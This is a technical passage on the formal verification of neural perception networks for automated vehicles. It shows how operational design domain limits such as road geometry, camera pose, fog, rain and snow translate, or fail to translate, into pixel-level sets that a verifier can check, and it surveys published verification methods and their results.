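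If the ODD includes only the narrow road, an image of the wide road is still in the feasible input set, because a state inside the ODD could have produced it. The detector for illegal inputs accepts the image, and the network may report an offset of 1 m, with a proven error bound, while the true offset is 1.5 m. The proof is still correct, since it covers only states in S, but nothing in the image shows that the vehicle has left S.

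If the ODD includes both roads, the problem affects the proof itself. Yang and Rinard measure a network's error on an image against every correct answer the image allows. Here the correct answers include 1 m and 1.5 m, so any network, however well trained, is wrong by at least 25 cm for one of the two states.

The manufacturer can rule out this case by fixing the height of the camera. Other cases are harder to remove. The Capri ODD allows a wet road and excludes ice, but a thin layer of clear ice on paving can look just like water. The image then doesn't contain the information needed to determine whether the shuttle is inside its ODD, so a larger network wouldn't help. A thermometer might provide some of the missing information.

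A precondition on pixels has to admit such an image because a permitted state can produce it. At best, the precondition describes the images that can occur inside the ODD, so an image that satisfies it may still have come from outside.

### The number of tiles

Tiler's running time depends mainly on the number of tiles, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 100 steps per parameter, two parameters need 100² = 10,000 tiles and six need 100⁶, or a trillion. For the Capri shuttle, wind, rainfall, the height and direction of the sun, the gradient of the path and the distance to a pedestrian already make six. The yes/no entries for surface conditions and features, such as wet road and cracks, multiply the total by up to 64.

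The road scene's 960,000 tiles took 15 hours on 40 processors. At the same speed, a trillion tiles would take those processors almost 1,800 years, even with frames of only 32 by 32 pixels.

Dividing a state space into a uniform grid takes the most computation. Adaptive tiling was about five times faster in the road scene, but with six parameters the speedup would have to be around a million to bring the work back to 15 hours. Not dividing a parameter at all gives a larger speedup, as Akinwande and colleagues did with the height of the sun, but this works only if the bounds remain tight enough across the parameter's full range. Yang and Rinard expect their method to suit problems with few state parameters and suggest using it on selected regions when there are more.

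Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification toolbox with a mode that provides such a guarantee by sampling from the input set when a full analysis is intractable. The computation required depends on how long the network takes to run rather than on its internal structure.

### Constraining pixels or verifying the composition

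The union of Tiler's boxes is a constraint on pixels that never rejects a feasible image, as a precondition for an ODD requires. But even for the road scene, where the world has only two parameters, the union consists of 960,000 boxes with 1,024 pairs of limits each, or about two billion numbers.

A pixel constraint also can't be paired with a single postcondition that requires the estimated distance to be within 1 m of the true distance, because the true distance varies from image to image and isn't one of the network's inputs. A single postcondition does work for a large set of images when it only requires the network to detect a pedestrian and every image contains one. Tiler handles the varying distances by giving each small box its own range of correct answers.

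The alternative is to leave the conditions in terms of world states and verify the observation process and the network together. If g produces one image per state, the property is

for all s in S, f(g(s)) is acceptable for s.

If g is a neural network made of operations the verifier supports, the verifier can treat g followed by f as one larger network whose inputs are attributes and unlisted variables instead of pixels. A limit such as "sun height from 0 to 90 degrees" can then serve directly as a precondition, like the limits on the five measurements in ACAS Xu. This closes the embedding gap that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, but only for images that g can produce.

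Composition also preserves the relationships between pixels. In the toy case, the pixel box for wetness from 0 to 1 gives scores between 0.34 and 0.59. Substituting g into the network's formula gives 0.39 + 0.15w, which ranges from 0.39 to 0.54. This range is tighter because composition never combines the dry paving with the wet coat. For large networks, the difference may be smaller, since verifiers usually approximate the intermediate layers.

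Some sets of images can preserve these relationships too. Tumlin and colleagues use star sets, which have the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a reference image, each vᵢ is a pattern of change across all the pixels, and the inequalities limit how strong each pattern can be, alone or in combination with others. The line in the toy example is a star set with one pattern, (−0.20, −0.20, −0.05), and a strength α between 0 and 1. This star set is exact because the example's g is linear in wetness. When a camera moves sideways, edges pass from one pixel to the next, so pixel brightness doesn't change linearly with the camera's position, and a star set can only approximate the set of images.

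The main weakness of verifying a composition is that the proof depends entirely on g. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. On simulated frames not used in training, their colour generator had a root-mean-square error of about 0.12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the radius of 0.1 at which the toy network already failed. A margin around each generated image could in principle cover the discrepancy, but a margin that large would bring back many of the false alarms of a pixel box.

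*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) similarly criticizes statistical models of an object detector's errors, because developers often cannot prove that such a model is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real detector might do. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) lists building accurate and verifiable models of visual signals among the main obstacles in the field.

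Composition is best justified when g comes from known physics instead of training data. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses such a generator for a camera that views a known flat target. The generator's parameters follow from coordinate transformations, which allows certified bounds on the error in the camera's estimated position and orientation.

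## Road layout and camera position

Road geometry translates into pixels better than any other part of an ODD. A known formula gives the position of a point in space in a photograph, and engineers can measure most of its parameters. The formula covers lane width, curve radius and slope. It also needs the camera's position and direction, which ODD taxonomies do not list.

### The projection formula

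The standard model is the pinhole camera, in which light travels in a straight line from each point of the scene through a single hole to the sensor. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, write the projection as

D · (u, v, 1)ᵀ = K R⁻¹ (P − t).

P is a point in the world, t is the camera's position and R is its rotation. The expression R⁻¹(P − t) gives the point's position relative to the camera. Textbooks usually combine R and t into one 3 by 4 table of numbers, the extrinsic matrix. The intrinsic matrix K describes the camera itself:

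```
    | f  0  cx |
K = | 0  f  cy |
    | 0  0  1  |
```

Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (cx, cy) is the pixel at which the camera points. D is the point's depth, or how far in front of the camera it lies. Dividing by D gives the pixel coordinates u and v and makes distant objects look small.

For a level camera pointing straight along the road, the formula reduces to

u = cx + f·X/Z and v = cy + f·Y/Z,

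where the point is X metres to the right, Y metres below the camera and Z metres ahead. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A lane 3.7 m wide at a distance of 30 m spans 1,000 × 3.7 / 30, or about 123 pixels. An ODD entry that allows lanes from 2.7 to 3.2 m wide becomes a range of 90 to 107 pixels at the same distance.

Slope changes the image only where the gradient changes. On a long, even hill, the vehicle tilts with the road, so the road ahead looks the same as on level ground. If the camera is 1.5 m above a level road, the surface 30 m ahead appears 50 pixels below the horizon. If the road starts to climb at 5% directly below the camera, the surface 30 m ahead is 1.5 m higher and appears level with the original horizon. The Capri ODD sets no maximum gradient, so it does not limit this shift.

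The camera's direction matters just as much. Turning the camera by 1° shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. A curve of 1,400 m radius shifts the lane centre by the same amount at a distance of 50 m. Anyone who formalises the road layout therefore has to state how accurately the camera is mounted and how far the vehicle may point away from the lane's direction.

### From a range of radii to a set of images

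On a curve of radius R, the lane centre at distance z lies about z²/(2R) to one side of the straight-ahead direction. For a radius of 500 m and a distance of 50 m, this is 2.5 m, or 50 pixels. (The exact figure for a circle is 6 mm more. That is only about a tenth of a pixel, but a proof would have to allow for it.)

Suppose an ODD allows straight roads and curves with a radius above 500 m, as the corrected rule for the second vehicle in BSI's annex does. The curvature k = 1/R is zero on a straight road and lies between −1/500 and 1/500 here, with the sign giving the direction of the bend. The shift in pixels, f·z·k/2, is proportional to k. At 50 m, the lane centre can appear up to 50 pixels to either side of the image's centre.

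The markings on a 3.7 m lane are 37 pixels to either side of the lane centre at this distance. The left marking can therefore appear from 87 pixels left of the image's centre to 13 pixels right of it, and the right marking from 13 pixels left to 87 pixels right. The two ranges overlap in the middle of the image, where a pixel may show the left marking, the right marking or bare road.

So a range of radii becomes a simple range of marking positions. The corresponding set of images is more complicated, because a verifier works with the brightness of fixed pixels. Consider three neighbouring pixels of dark road, with brightness 0, and a white line one pixel wide that moves across them as the curvature increases:

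(1, 0, 0) → (0.5, 0.5, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0.5, 0.5) → (0, 0, 1).

These images form a path with a corner at (0, 1, 0). Boxes, polytopes and star sets are all convex, so they contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. A convex set that contains the first and last images must also contain their midpoint, (0.5, 0, 0.5). This image has two faint lines with a gap between them, and no curvature produces it. Avoiding over-approximation therefore requires splitting the range. The smallest convex set that contains the path is a triangle with the three whole-pixel images as its corners. The box is much larger and includes (0, 0, 0), an image with no line.

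Splitting the range at the corner gives two straight segments, each exact. A full image has far more corners. The marking moves half as many pixels at 25 m as at 50 m, so the corners occur at different curvatures in different rows. Blurring and perspective also turn many of the straight pieces into curves.

### A LiDAR robot with exact image regions

Splitting gives an exact result with a manageable number of pieces for one kind of sensor, a LiDAR scanner that sends out beams at evenly spaced angles. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies a robot that uses such a scanner as it moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight edges. A neural network turns the measured distances into steering commands. The paper aims to find every starting state from which the robot provably never hits an obstacle or the outer wall.

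Each distance is first converted into the position of the point that the beam hits, relative to the robot. Suppose that the robot is at (x, y) and a long wall runs along the line x = 10. A beam at 45° hits the wall at a point 10 − x to the right of the robot and 10 − x above it. Both numbers change linearly as the robot moves. This holds for every beam as long as it keeps hitting the same edge, so within such a region the whole LiDAR image is

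d = Pζ + Q,

where ζ is the robot's position and P and Q are constants for that region. The formula breaks down only when a beam slides past a corner and hits something else.

Sun and colleagues find the boundaries of the regions by drawing a line backwards from every corner in the direction of every beam, until it meets an obstacle. Eight beams and ten corners give at most 80 lines. Because two straight lines cross at most once, the number of regions grows at most with the square of the number of lines, not exponentially as Sun and colleagues describe. It still grows fast enough that they first check large regions based on a few beams, and check smaller ones only where necessary.

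The proof then has three steps.

1. Divide the robot's states into cells. Each cell combines one region of the floor with a small range of each remaining variable, such as speed.
2. Assume that the robot can go from any cell to any other, and delete each transition that a solver proves impossible.
3. Mark the cells that touch an obstacle or the outer wall as unsafe. Add every cell with a remaining transition to an unsafe cell, and repeat until nothing changes. The cells left over are safe.

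The second step takes most of the computation. The network consists of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each is either on or off, so a network with 100 of them has 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10³⁰. One solver proposes a pattern, and another checks whether it is consistent with the region, the image formula, the network's weights and the robot's motion. If it isn't, the second solver returns a small set of conflicting constraints, which usually rules out many other patterns.

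The procedure can err only by marking safe cells as unsafe, which may happen when the solver fails to delete a transition. The robot therefore never collides when it starts from a cell marked safe. Sun and colleagues tested the procedure in simulations with increasingly complex networks.

The method makes two simplifying assumptions: the scanner always faces the same way, as on a drone that never turns, and every obstacle is on the map. Without the first, rotating the beams would introduce sines and cosines of the heading. LiDAR also makes the problem easier than a camera would, since the distance it measures doesn't depend on the colour or texture of the wall.

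### A camera rebuilt as a neural network

A camera image is not a linear function of camera position, even when every ray keeps hitting the same surface, because the projection divides by depth. A ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions, so it can't perform this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) avoided this problem in *NNLander-VeriF* by changing the variables. Their example is an aircraft approaching a runway under the control of a neural network.

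The runway consists of two parallel lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. The camera takes images of 16 by 16 pixels, and each pixel is 1 if a runway line crosses it and 0 otherwise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and by the quantity ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, rather than by its position and pitch. This moves the division by depth into the conversion from the aircraft's state to these five numbers.

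The last step is to determine which pixels the runway line crosses. The line segment crosses an edge of a pixel if the segment's ends lie on opposite sides of the line through that edge, and the two corners at the ends of the edge lie on opposite sides of the runway line. Each of these tests compares the signs of two quantities that are linear in ζ₁ to ζ₅. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and ReLUs can compute an absolute value because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The whole camera model therefore becomes a neural network whose weights come from the camera's geometry rather than from training.

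This network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 per line for a 16 by 16 image. The trained network that controls the aircraft has only two layers of 128 neurons. Joining the two gives a single network that maps ζ to the control command and that an ordinary verifier can analyse. This is an instance of verifying the composition of g and f, where g is exact for the idealised runway.

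In the experiment, the aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s in line with the runway, so only its distance, height and pitch vary. A grid divides the space of image coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. Santa Cruz and Shoukry first found that the control command could vary by up to 1.1 within a cube without breaking the safety property. They then used a verifier to check that the joined network stayed within this limit. Building and checking the model of the aircraft's motion took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each candidate limit. The verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours at that rate.

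They report that the network satisfied the property, but the property is narrow. It requires the aircraft to avoid one unsafe combination of position and pitch (800 m along the runway's axis at a height of 200 m, with a pitch of 1 radian). The check also covers only 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds of flight, whereas a landing that they plot takes about 1,000 steps. Proving that the aircraft always touches down on the runway would be far more demanding.

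Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their camera model has no noise and that the computation required grows with the number of pixels. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, the same construction would need about 141 million ReLUs per line.

### Certifying small camera movements

The scenes for the LiDAR robot and the landing aircraft are simple enough to describe completely. Another line of work takes a given scene and proves that a network's output stays the same when the camera moves slightly. This addresses mounting errors, vibration and the vehicle pitching when it brakes.

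Small camera movements can have a large effect. Hu and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 household objects in a simulated room, and counted an image as correct only if the network gave the right answer from each of 100 nearby camera positions. When the camera could move up to 5 cm sideways, the accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 88% to 63%, even though it had been trained with moved cameras.

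Their remedy, camera motion smoothing, replaces the network with an average. It generates many views of the scene from randomly displaced cameras, runs the network on each, and chooses the class with the highest average probability. If the displacements along one axis follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change for any movement smaller than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

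Here p_A is a lower bound on the average probability of the top class, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 10 cm, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified distance is about 13 cm.

The guarantee holds with 99% confidence, because Hu and colleagues estimated the averages from 1,000 views per image. For forward and backward movements of up to 10 cm, they certified correct answers on 81.7% of test images. For left or right turns of up to 2.5°, the 50-layer network reached 96.7%. The method works with networks of any size, since it only has to run them. But it certifies the averaged classifier rather than the original network, and it needs a dense three-dimensional scan of the surroundings to generate the displaced views. For the Capri shuttle, someone would have to scan the park and update the scan as the plants grew.

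Later work reduced the computation or strengthened the guarantee. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) applies the random variation to pixels instead of camera positions, which avoids much of the computationally heavy rendering. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) offers a deterministic guarantee, on the grounds that the possible error in a probabilistic certificate is unacceptable in safety-critical uses. Its method still relies on a dense scan, and it is faster than smoothing for small movements. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends the approach from object recognition to the actions that a robot's network selects.

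Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, give a deterministic guarantee without a scan, but only for flat surfaces such as traffic signs and road markings. When a camera moves relative to a flat surface, a single matrix converts the old pixel positions into the new ones:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

R and t now describe the movement between the two views, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula holds for any scene, flat or not.

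Each pixel's brightness is then a function of the movement. Durand and colleagues bound this function by sampling it at several points and using a limit on its slope to cover the gaps. If a pixel has brightness 0.40 at 0° and 0.44 at 1°, and its brightness can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, it can't exceed 0.52 anywhere in between. As with Tiler's boxes, samples alone would not be enough for a proof. The final bounds are piecewise linear functions of the angle, so they preserve some of the relationship between pixels that a box discards.

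The method certified the following shares of 100 test images per dataset.

| Camera rotation, 0 to 5° | Handwritten digits | Small photographs of objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Average verification time | 8 s | 41 s | 1.5 h |

The method certified none of the traffic sign images. This result is the most relevant to driving, and Durand and colleagues take it as evidence that these networks are fragile. It doesn't show that every sign would be misread, because the verifier timed out in 178 cases and some of its counterexamples may be false alarms. Even so, having no certified images is of no use to a manufacturer. The results were not much better for a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, which was trained on LARD, a dataset of images from a defined landing approach cone.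 The method certified 16% of images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

A certificate of this kind also covers only one photograph, with the light, the weather and the dirt on the sign unchanged as the camera moves. The photograph doesn't contain everything the moved camera would see, so Durand and colleagues have to fill in the edges of the new view. For object photographs turned by up to 2.5°, the certified share rose from 34% with black edges to 42% with edges that repeated the image.

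### What the formula leaves out

Projection determines which point of the road a pixel shows, but not how bright that point is. The idealised runway avoids this problem because it is only black and white, and Durand and colleagues take the brightness from a photograph. The Capri ODD allows slabs, cobbles, asphalt and cracks, and the geometry of the path doesn't determine their colours or patterns. A 1 cm joint between two slabs spans 2 pixels at 5 m, so such details show clearly in the image.

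Worn markings raise the same problem. A marking that fades evenly needs only one extra parameter, ranging from fresh paint to bare asphalt, but real paint wears off in patches, and each patch would need its own parameter. An engineer could let every pixel of the marking vary independently over that range, but the set would then include a road with no visible marking, on which no network could find the lane. To exclude that case, the engineer must set a minimum amount of visible paint, which ISO leaves to the writer of the ODD.

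Occlusion is simple to calculate for a known object. A car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 10 m covers 180 pixels, so it can hide the entire lane at 30 m, which spans only 123. But an ODD doesn't fix the number, shape or position of the occluding objects. Each additional object adds several parameters to the world state, and a pixel's value jumps when the object's outline crosses it, as a LiDAR reading does when the beam passes a corner.

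Some scenery attributes have no geometry to project. BSI's road types include distributor roads, which are defined by their function of carrying traffic between main routes and local streets, and can differ in width, number of lanes and curvature. An engineer would have to replace the category with ranges for these properties, from a survey or a design manual, and then check that every road on the vehicle's route falls within them. The Capri shuttle's "shared space" is even less specific because it may have no lanes or kerbs. The ODD lists geometry as "straight lines and curves" without giving a radius, so the numbers for the projection formula would have to come from measurements of the park's paths.

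## Weather: fog, rain and snow

Weather changes the light on its way from the scene to the camera. For fog, an old equation links meteorological optical range (MOR), the unit the standards use, to pixel brightness. Rain and snow, which the Capri ODD limits, also add streaks, flakes, puddles and white ground to the image, and no single equation covers all of these.

### The fog equation

Fog dims an object by scattering part of its light out of the line of sight. It also scatters daylight into the line of sight, which lays a pale veil over the object. The German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder published an equation in 1924 that combines the two effects:

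I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−b·d).

J is the object's brightness in clear air, and I is its brightness through the fog. The airlight A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that remains after travelling the distance d, and the scattering coefficient b measures how dense the fog is.

The definition of MOR fixes b. Over a distance equal to the MOR, 5% of the light survives, so exp(−b·MOR) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

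b = ln(20)/MOR ≈ 3.0/MOR.

An MOR of 100 m corresponds to b = 0.030 per metre, and 200 m corresponds to 0.015. An ODD entry such as "MOR of at least 100 m" therefore becomes the interval 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.030, where b = 0 is perfectly clear air.

Suppose that the airlight is 0.8 and the MOR lies between 100 and 200 m.

| | Clear air | MOR 200 m | MOR 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark object at 50 m | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.643 |
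| White marking at 20 m | 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.855 |

Both values approach 0.8 as the fog thickens. Because they depend on the same b, they move together along a curve. If x is the brightness of the dark object and y that of the marking, the curve is

y = 0.8 + 0.1·((0.8 − x)/0.7)^0.4,

where 0.4 is the ratio of the two distances. A box around the curve contains the whole rectangle, including the point (0.469, 0.855), at which thin fog covers the object and dense fog covers the marking. No uniform fog produces that image.

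The extra images do the most harm when a network relies on the contrast between neighbouring surfaces. For example, suppose a coat of brightness 0.1 is in front of a wall of brightness 0.3, both 50 m away. In fog, their brightness differs by 0.2·t, which shrinks from 0.095 to 0.045 as the MOR falls from 200 to 100 m, but the coat stays darker than the wall. The box also admits a coat of brightness 0.643 in front of a wall of brightness 0.564, which reverses the contrast, so a verifier would report failures that fog cannot cause.

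Verifying the composition of the fog equation and the network, with b as the input, avoids this. The exponential is not piecewise linear, but it is convex, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. Between 100 and 200 m, replacing the exponential with its chord changes the dark object's brightness by at most 0.016. Splitting the range of b into four pieces reduces this error to about 0.001, less than one grey level out of 255. The splitting requires little computation because a single parameter describes the fog in the whole image.

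### What the equation takes for granted

The equation needs the depth of every pixel. Only the ratio d/MOR matters, so an error of 10% in depth has about the same effect as an error of 10% in the MOR. If the dark object could be anywhere from 45 to 55 m away, its brightness at a MOR of 100 m would range from 0.618 to 0.665. The projection formula gives the depth of a flat road, but the depth of trees and pedestrians has to come from a scan or an estimate.

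The fog also has to be uniform. Real fog drifts in banks, so the product b·d becomes a sum over the different densities along each line of sight, and neighbouring pixels can no longer share one b.

No ODD taxonomy lists the airlight, A, which depends on the sun, the clouds and the time of day. If A can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the dark object's brightness at a MOR of 100 m ranges from 0.41 to 0.72. This range is wider than the one from halving the MOR. At night, headlamps and streetlights illuminate the fog unevenly, so one value of A isn't enough.

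The equation adds amounts of light, but most cameras store brightness on a curve that brightens dark tones. With a typical curve (the power 1/2.2), the dark object at a MOR of 200 m has a stored value of 0.71. Applying the equation directly to stored values would give 0.64, an error of 17 grey levels. Automatic exposure would also shift the stored values.

The definition of MOR weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye. BSI warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at wavelengths people can see. In fog, the difference between the eye and an ordinary camera is small, because water droplets scatter all visible colours about equally. Fine smoke scatters blue more than red, so each colour channel would need its own b.

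Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried the equation in a verification project and abandoned it. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, they compared it with the fog in CARLA, a driving simulator. The equation accounted for about 85% of the variation in brightness in the road area (R² = 0.848), but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the equation's fog than to CARLA's. CARLA's fog is also artificial, so the comparison doesn't show which is closer to real fog. It does show that a good fit in brightness can miss differences that matter to a network.

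### Rain

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that an average density describes them well. Raindrops are 0.1 to 10 mm across, and *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) argues that a model has to treat each one separately. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues extended that work in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020). Their method adds rain at a chosen rate R, in mm/h, to a photograph taken in dry weather.

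1. Draw the drops. The rate determines how many drops of each size the air contains on average. In the classic formula by Marshall and Palmer, based on measurements in Ottawa in the 1940s, the number of drops falls with their diameter D in millimetres as exp(−4.1·R^(−0.21)·D). At 10 mm/h, this gives about 250 drops larger than 1 mm per cubic metre. A simulator places the drops at random and lets them fall.
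2. Add the distant drops as a veil. About 99% of drops cover less than one pixel, and together they act like thin fog with t = exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d). The only plausible unit for d here is kilometres. At 10 mm/h, t is then 0.93 at a distance of 50 m, as in fog with a MOR of about 2 km.
3. Add the nearby drops as streaks. The method takes a streak from a database, stretches it along the drop's path and sets its brightness. A drop gathers light from a field of view of 165°, much wider than the camera's, so its brightness depends partly on things outside the picture.
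4. Restore the average brightness of the image, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

The first two steps give a veil that depends only on the rain rate and the depth. The streaks, however, are random. Two photographs taken a moment apart at the same rate have streaks in different places, and a limit of 10 mm/h does not cap the number of drops near the lens. A guarantee for rain therefore has to be probabilistic, like the one Yang and Rinard gave for LiDAR noise.

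Individual streaks are faint, however. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 m/s and passes any given point in 0.3 ms. In a 5 ms exposure, the value Tremblay and colleagues assume for one of their cameras, the drop covers that point for 6% of the time, so the pixel is 94% background and 6% drop. For a 5 mm drop, about as large as raindrops usually get, the drop's share is 11%. An engineer could therefore allow every pixel to vary by these small amounts and ignore the shape of the streaks. A shorter exposure shortens the streaks but makes them less faint.

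The larger difficulty is everything that the rainfall rate doesn't control. In about 6,000 rainy frames from the driving dataset nuScenes, Tremblay and colleagues saw dark scenes and blurred drops on the lens, but no falling rain. An object detector was about half as accurate on a sample of these frames as it was in clear weather. Some of the loss may come from differences between the scenes, but the veil and the streaks, the two effects linked to the rainfall rate, seem to have contributed little.

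Drops on the lens depend on the wiper, the housing and the time since the last wipe. Reflections depend on what stands above the wet surface, so calculating them requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. Road wetness depends on past rain, so a road can be soaked while the rainfall rate is zero.

Tremblay and colleagues also trained a network to turn dry photographs into rainy ones. It added convincing wetness, and 67 volunteers gave its images an average realism score of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for the physical method and 0.77 for real photographs. But users cannot control the amount of rain, and in one image the network drew the reflection of a nonexistent pole.

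### Snow

Converting snowfall into pixel values is less certain, because BSI grades snowfall by the distance an observer can see, which depends on the faintest contrast the observer can make out. The Capri ODD allows light and moderate snow, which means a visibility of at least 500 m. If that distance is treated as a MOR, b is at most 0.006 per metre, and the dark object at 50 m has a brightness of up to 0.28. But MOR uses a contrast threshold of 5%, while Koschmieder assumed that people can still make out a contrast of 2%. With his threshold, the same 500 m raises the limits to 0.0078 per metre for b and 0.33 for brightness.

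Snowflakes near the camera are a bigger obstacle than raindrops. A flake 1 cm across that falls at 1 m/s takes 10 ms to pass a point, which is longer than the 5 ms exposure. When the vehicle is stationary, the flake can therefore hide the point for the whole exposure, and the small allowance used for rain streaks is not enough to cover this.

Snow on the ground changes the camera image most. The Capri checklist permits "small depths only", which makes sense for the wheels, but a centimetre of snow on a path looks much like ten to a camera. The limit therefore does not specify whether the paving will appear grey, white or patchy.

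*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes from such cases that simple equations often cannot describe a change in weather, and that a trained network must then replace them in the specification.

### Proofs under haze, blur and fog

The first proofs of this kind used image filters instead of physical models of weather. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) covered twelve transformations, including blurring. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, came closer to weather with formulas for haze, contrast and blur, each with a strength ε from 0 to 1. Their haze formula is

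x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C,

where x is a pixel's original value and C is the colour of the haze. This is the fog equation with ε = 1 − t, C as the airlight and one depth for the whole image.

Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to recognise speed signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels, then searched for the smallest ε that causes an error on each image. They used ordinary testing for all six networks and all three effects (haze, contrast and blur), but used the formal verifier Marabou only for haze, on the two smallest networks and 30 images. Haze suits this kind of verifier because each pixel is a linear function of ε, whereas ε appears in a divisor in the contrast formula and inside an exponential in the blur formula.

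The table gives three of the verified images. The norm-ball columns contain the smallest change to individual pixels that causes an error.

| Image | Norm ball, network 1A | Norm ball, network 1B | Haze, network 1A | Haze, network 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |

On images 4 and 52, network 1B is more robust than network 1A by the usual norm-ball measure but tolerates less haze. On image 114, the two networks are equally robust by that measure, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze. A norm-ball robustness certificate is therefore a poor predictor of how a network behaves in fog.

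DeepCert gives ε no unit, but the fog equation can convert it to a MOR in metres, because a sign that fills the image is all at roughly the same distance. At 20 m, the haze of 0.623 would correspond to a MOR of about 61 m and the haze of 0.225 to about 235 m. The dataset doesn't record the distances, so these figures are only illustrations.

For the speed signs, formal verification and testing found the same values of ε for all 30 images. A second set of networks, which classified photographs of animals and vehicles, produced one exception, where testing reported the first error at ε = 0.365 but the verifier Marabou found one at 0.072. The network was also wrong at 0.15, right at 0.18, and wrong again at 0.365. Testing missed the errors at lower ε because it used a binary search, which assumes that more haze is always worse.

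*veriFIRE* (2026) extends these methods to a more realistic system, an industrial wildfire detector whose images are subject to blur. The sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact blur function, but it used operations too complex for current verifiers. The developers therefore trained a small network to approximate the function from four inputs (two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target) and placed this network in front of the detector. They consider the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

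Ghalan and colleagues verified steering networks in simulated fog. They trained two networks for each of two roads, one on clear weather alone and one on a mix of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. At points along each route, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, and blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

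The verifier, CROWN, takes a range of s and returns a range guaranteed to contain the steering command. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces for each view and averaged the steering changes along the route. They certified a network if this average could not exceed 0.84°, the sustained error they calculated would take the car out of its lane at 20 mph.

| Road | Training | Simulated drive in fog | Verification |
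|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear weather only | Stays in lane | Certified |
| Highway | Mixed | Stays in lane | Certified |
| Urban road | Clear weather only | Leaves lane | Not certified |
| Urban road | Mixed | Stays in lane | Not certified |

The proof lets the fog's strength change from one view to the next, and Ghalan and colleagues found a sequence of strengths that exceeds the limit by 18%. The last row is therefore not a false alarm in the usual sense, although a drive through uniform fog never produces such a sequence.

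The third row is harder to interpret. The average steering change was only 0.69 times the limit in full fog, but reached 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failed drives to this larger change, but the car drove in full fog, so it never met the intermediate strengths. Something else must have made it leave its lane, perhaps views from off-centre positions that the proof didn't include.

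The blend also doesn't exactly match any uniform fog. In an even blend of clear air and fog with a MOR of 100 m, an object at 50 m looks as it would in fog with a MOR of about 305 m, while an object at 20 m looks as it would at about 235 m. The error at s = 0.41 may therefore lie outside the feasible input set, and Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven in the intermediate conditions. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element, which a blend of two images can't represent.

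### Severity levels without units

Most research on networks in bad weather uses corruption benchmarks, which apply artificial damage to ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the template for these, ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption, including fog, frost and snow, each at five levels of severity. An ODD can't refer to "fog, level 3", because the level is a position in a list of settings that the programmers chose.

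The fog cannot be expressed in a physical unit because the fog equation depends on b·d and the ImageNet photographs have no depth data. According to an earlier version of the benchmark (2018), an algorithm for random fractal patterns draws a new cloud for each image. A distant hill and a nearby hand can therefore receive the same amount of fog.

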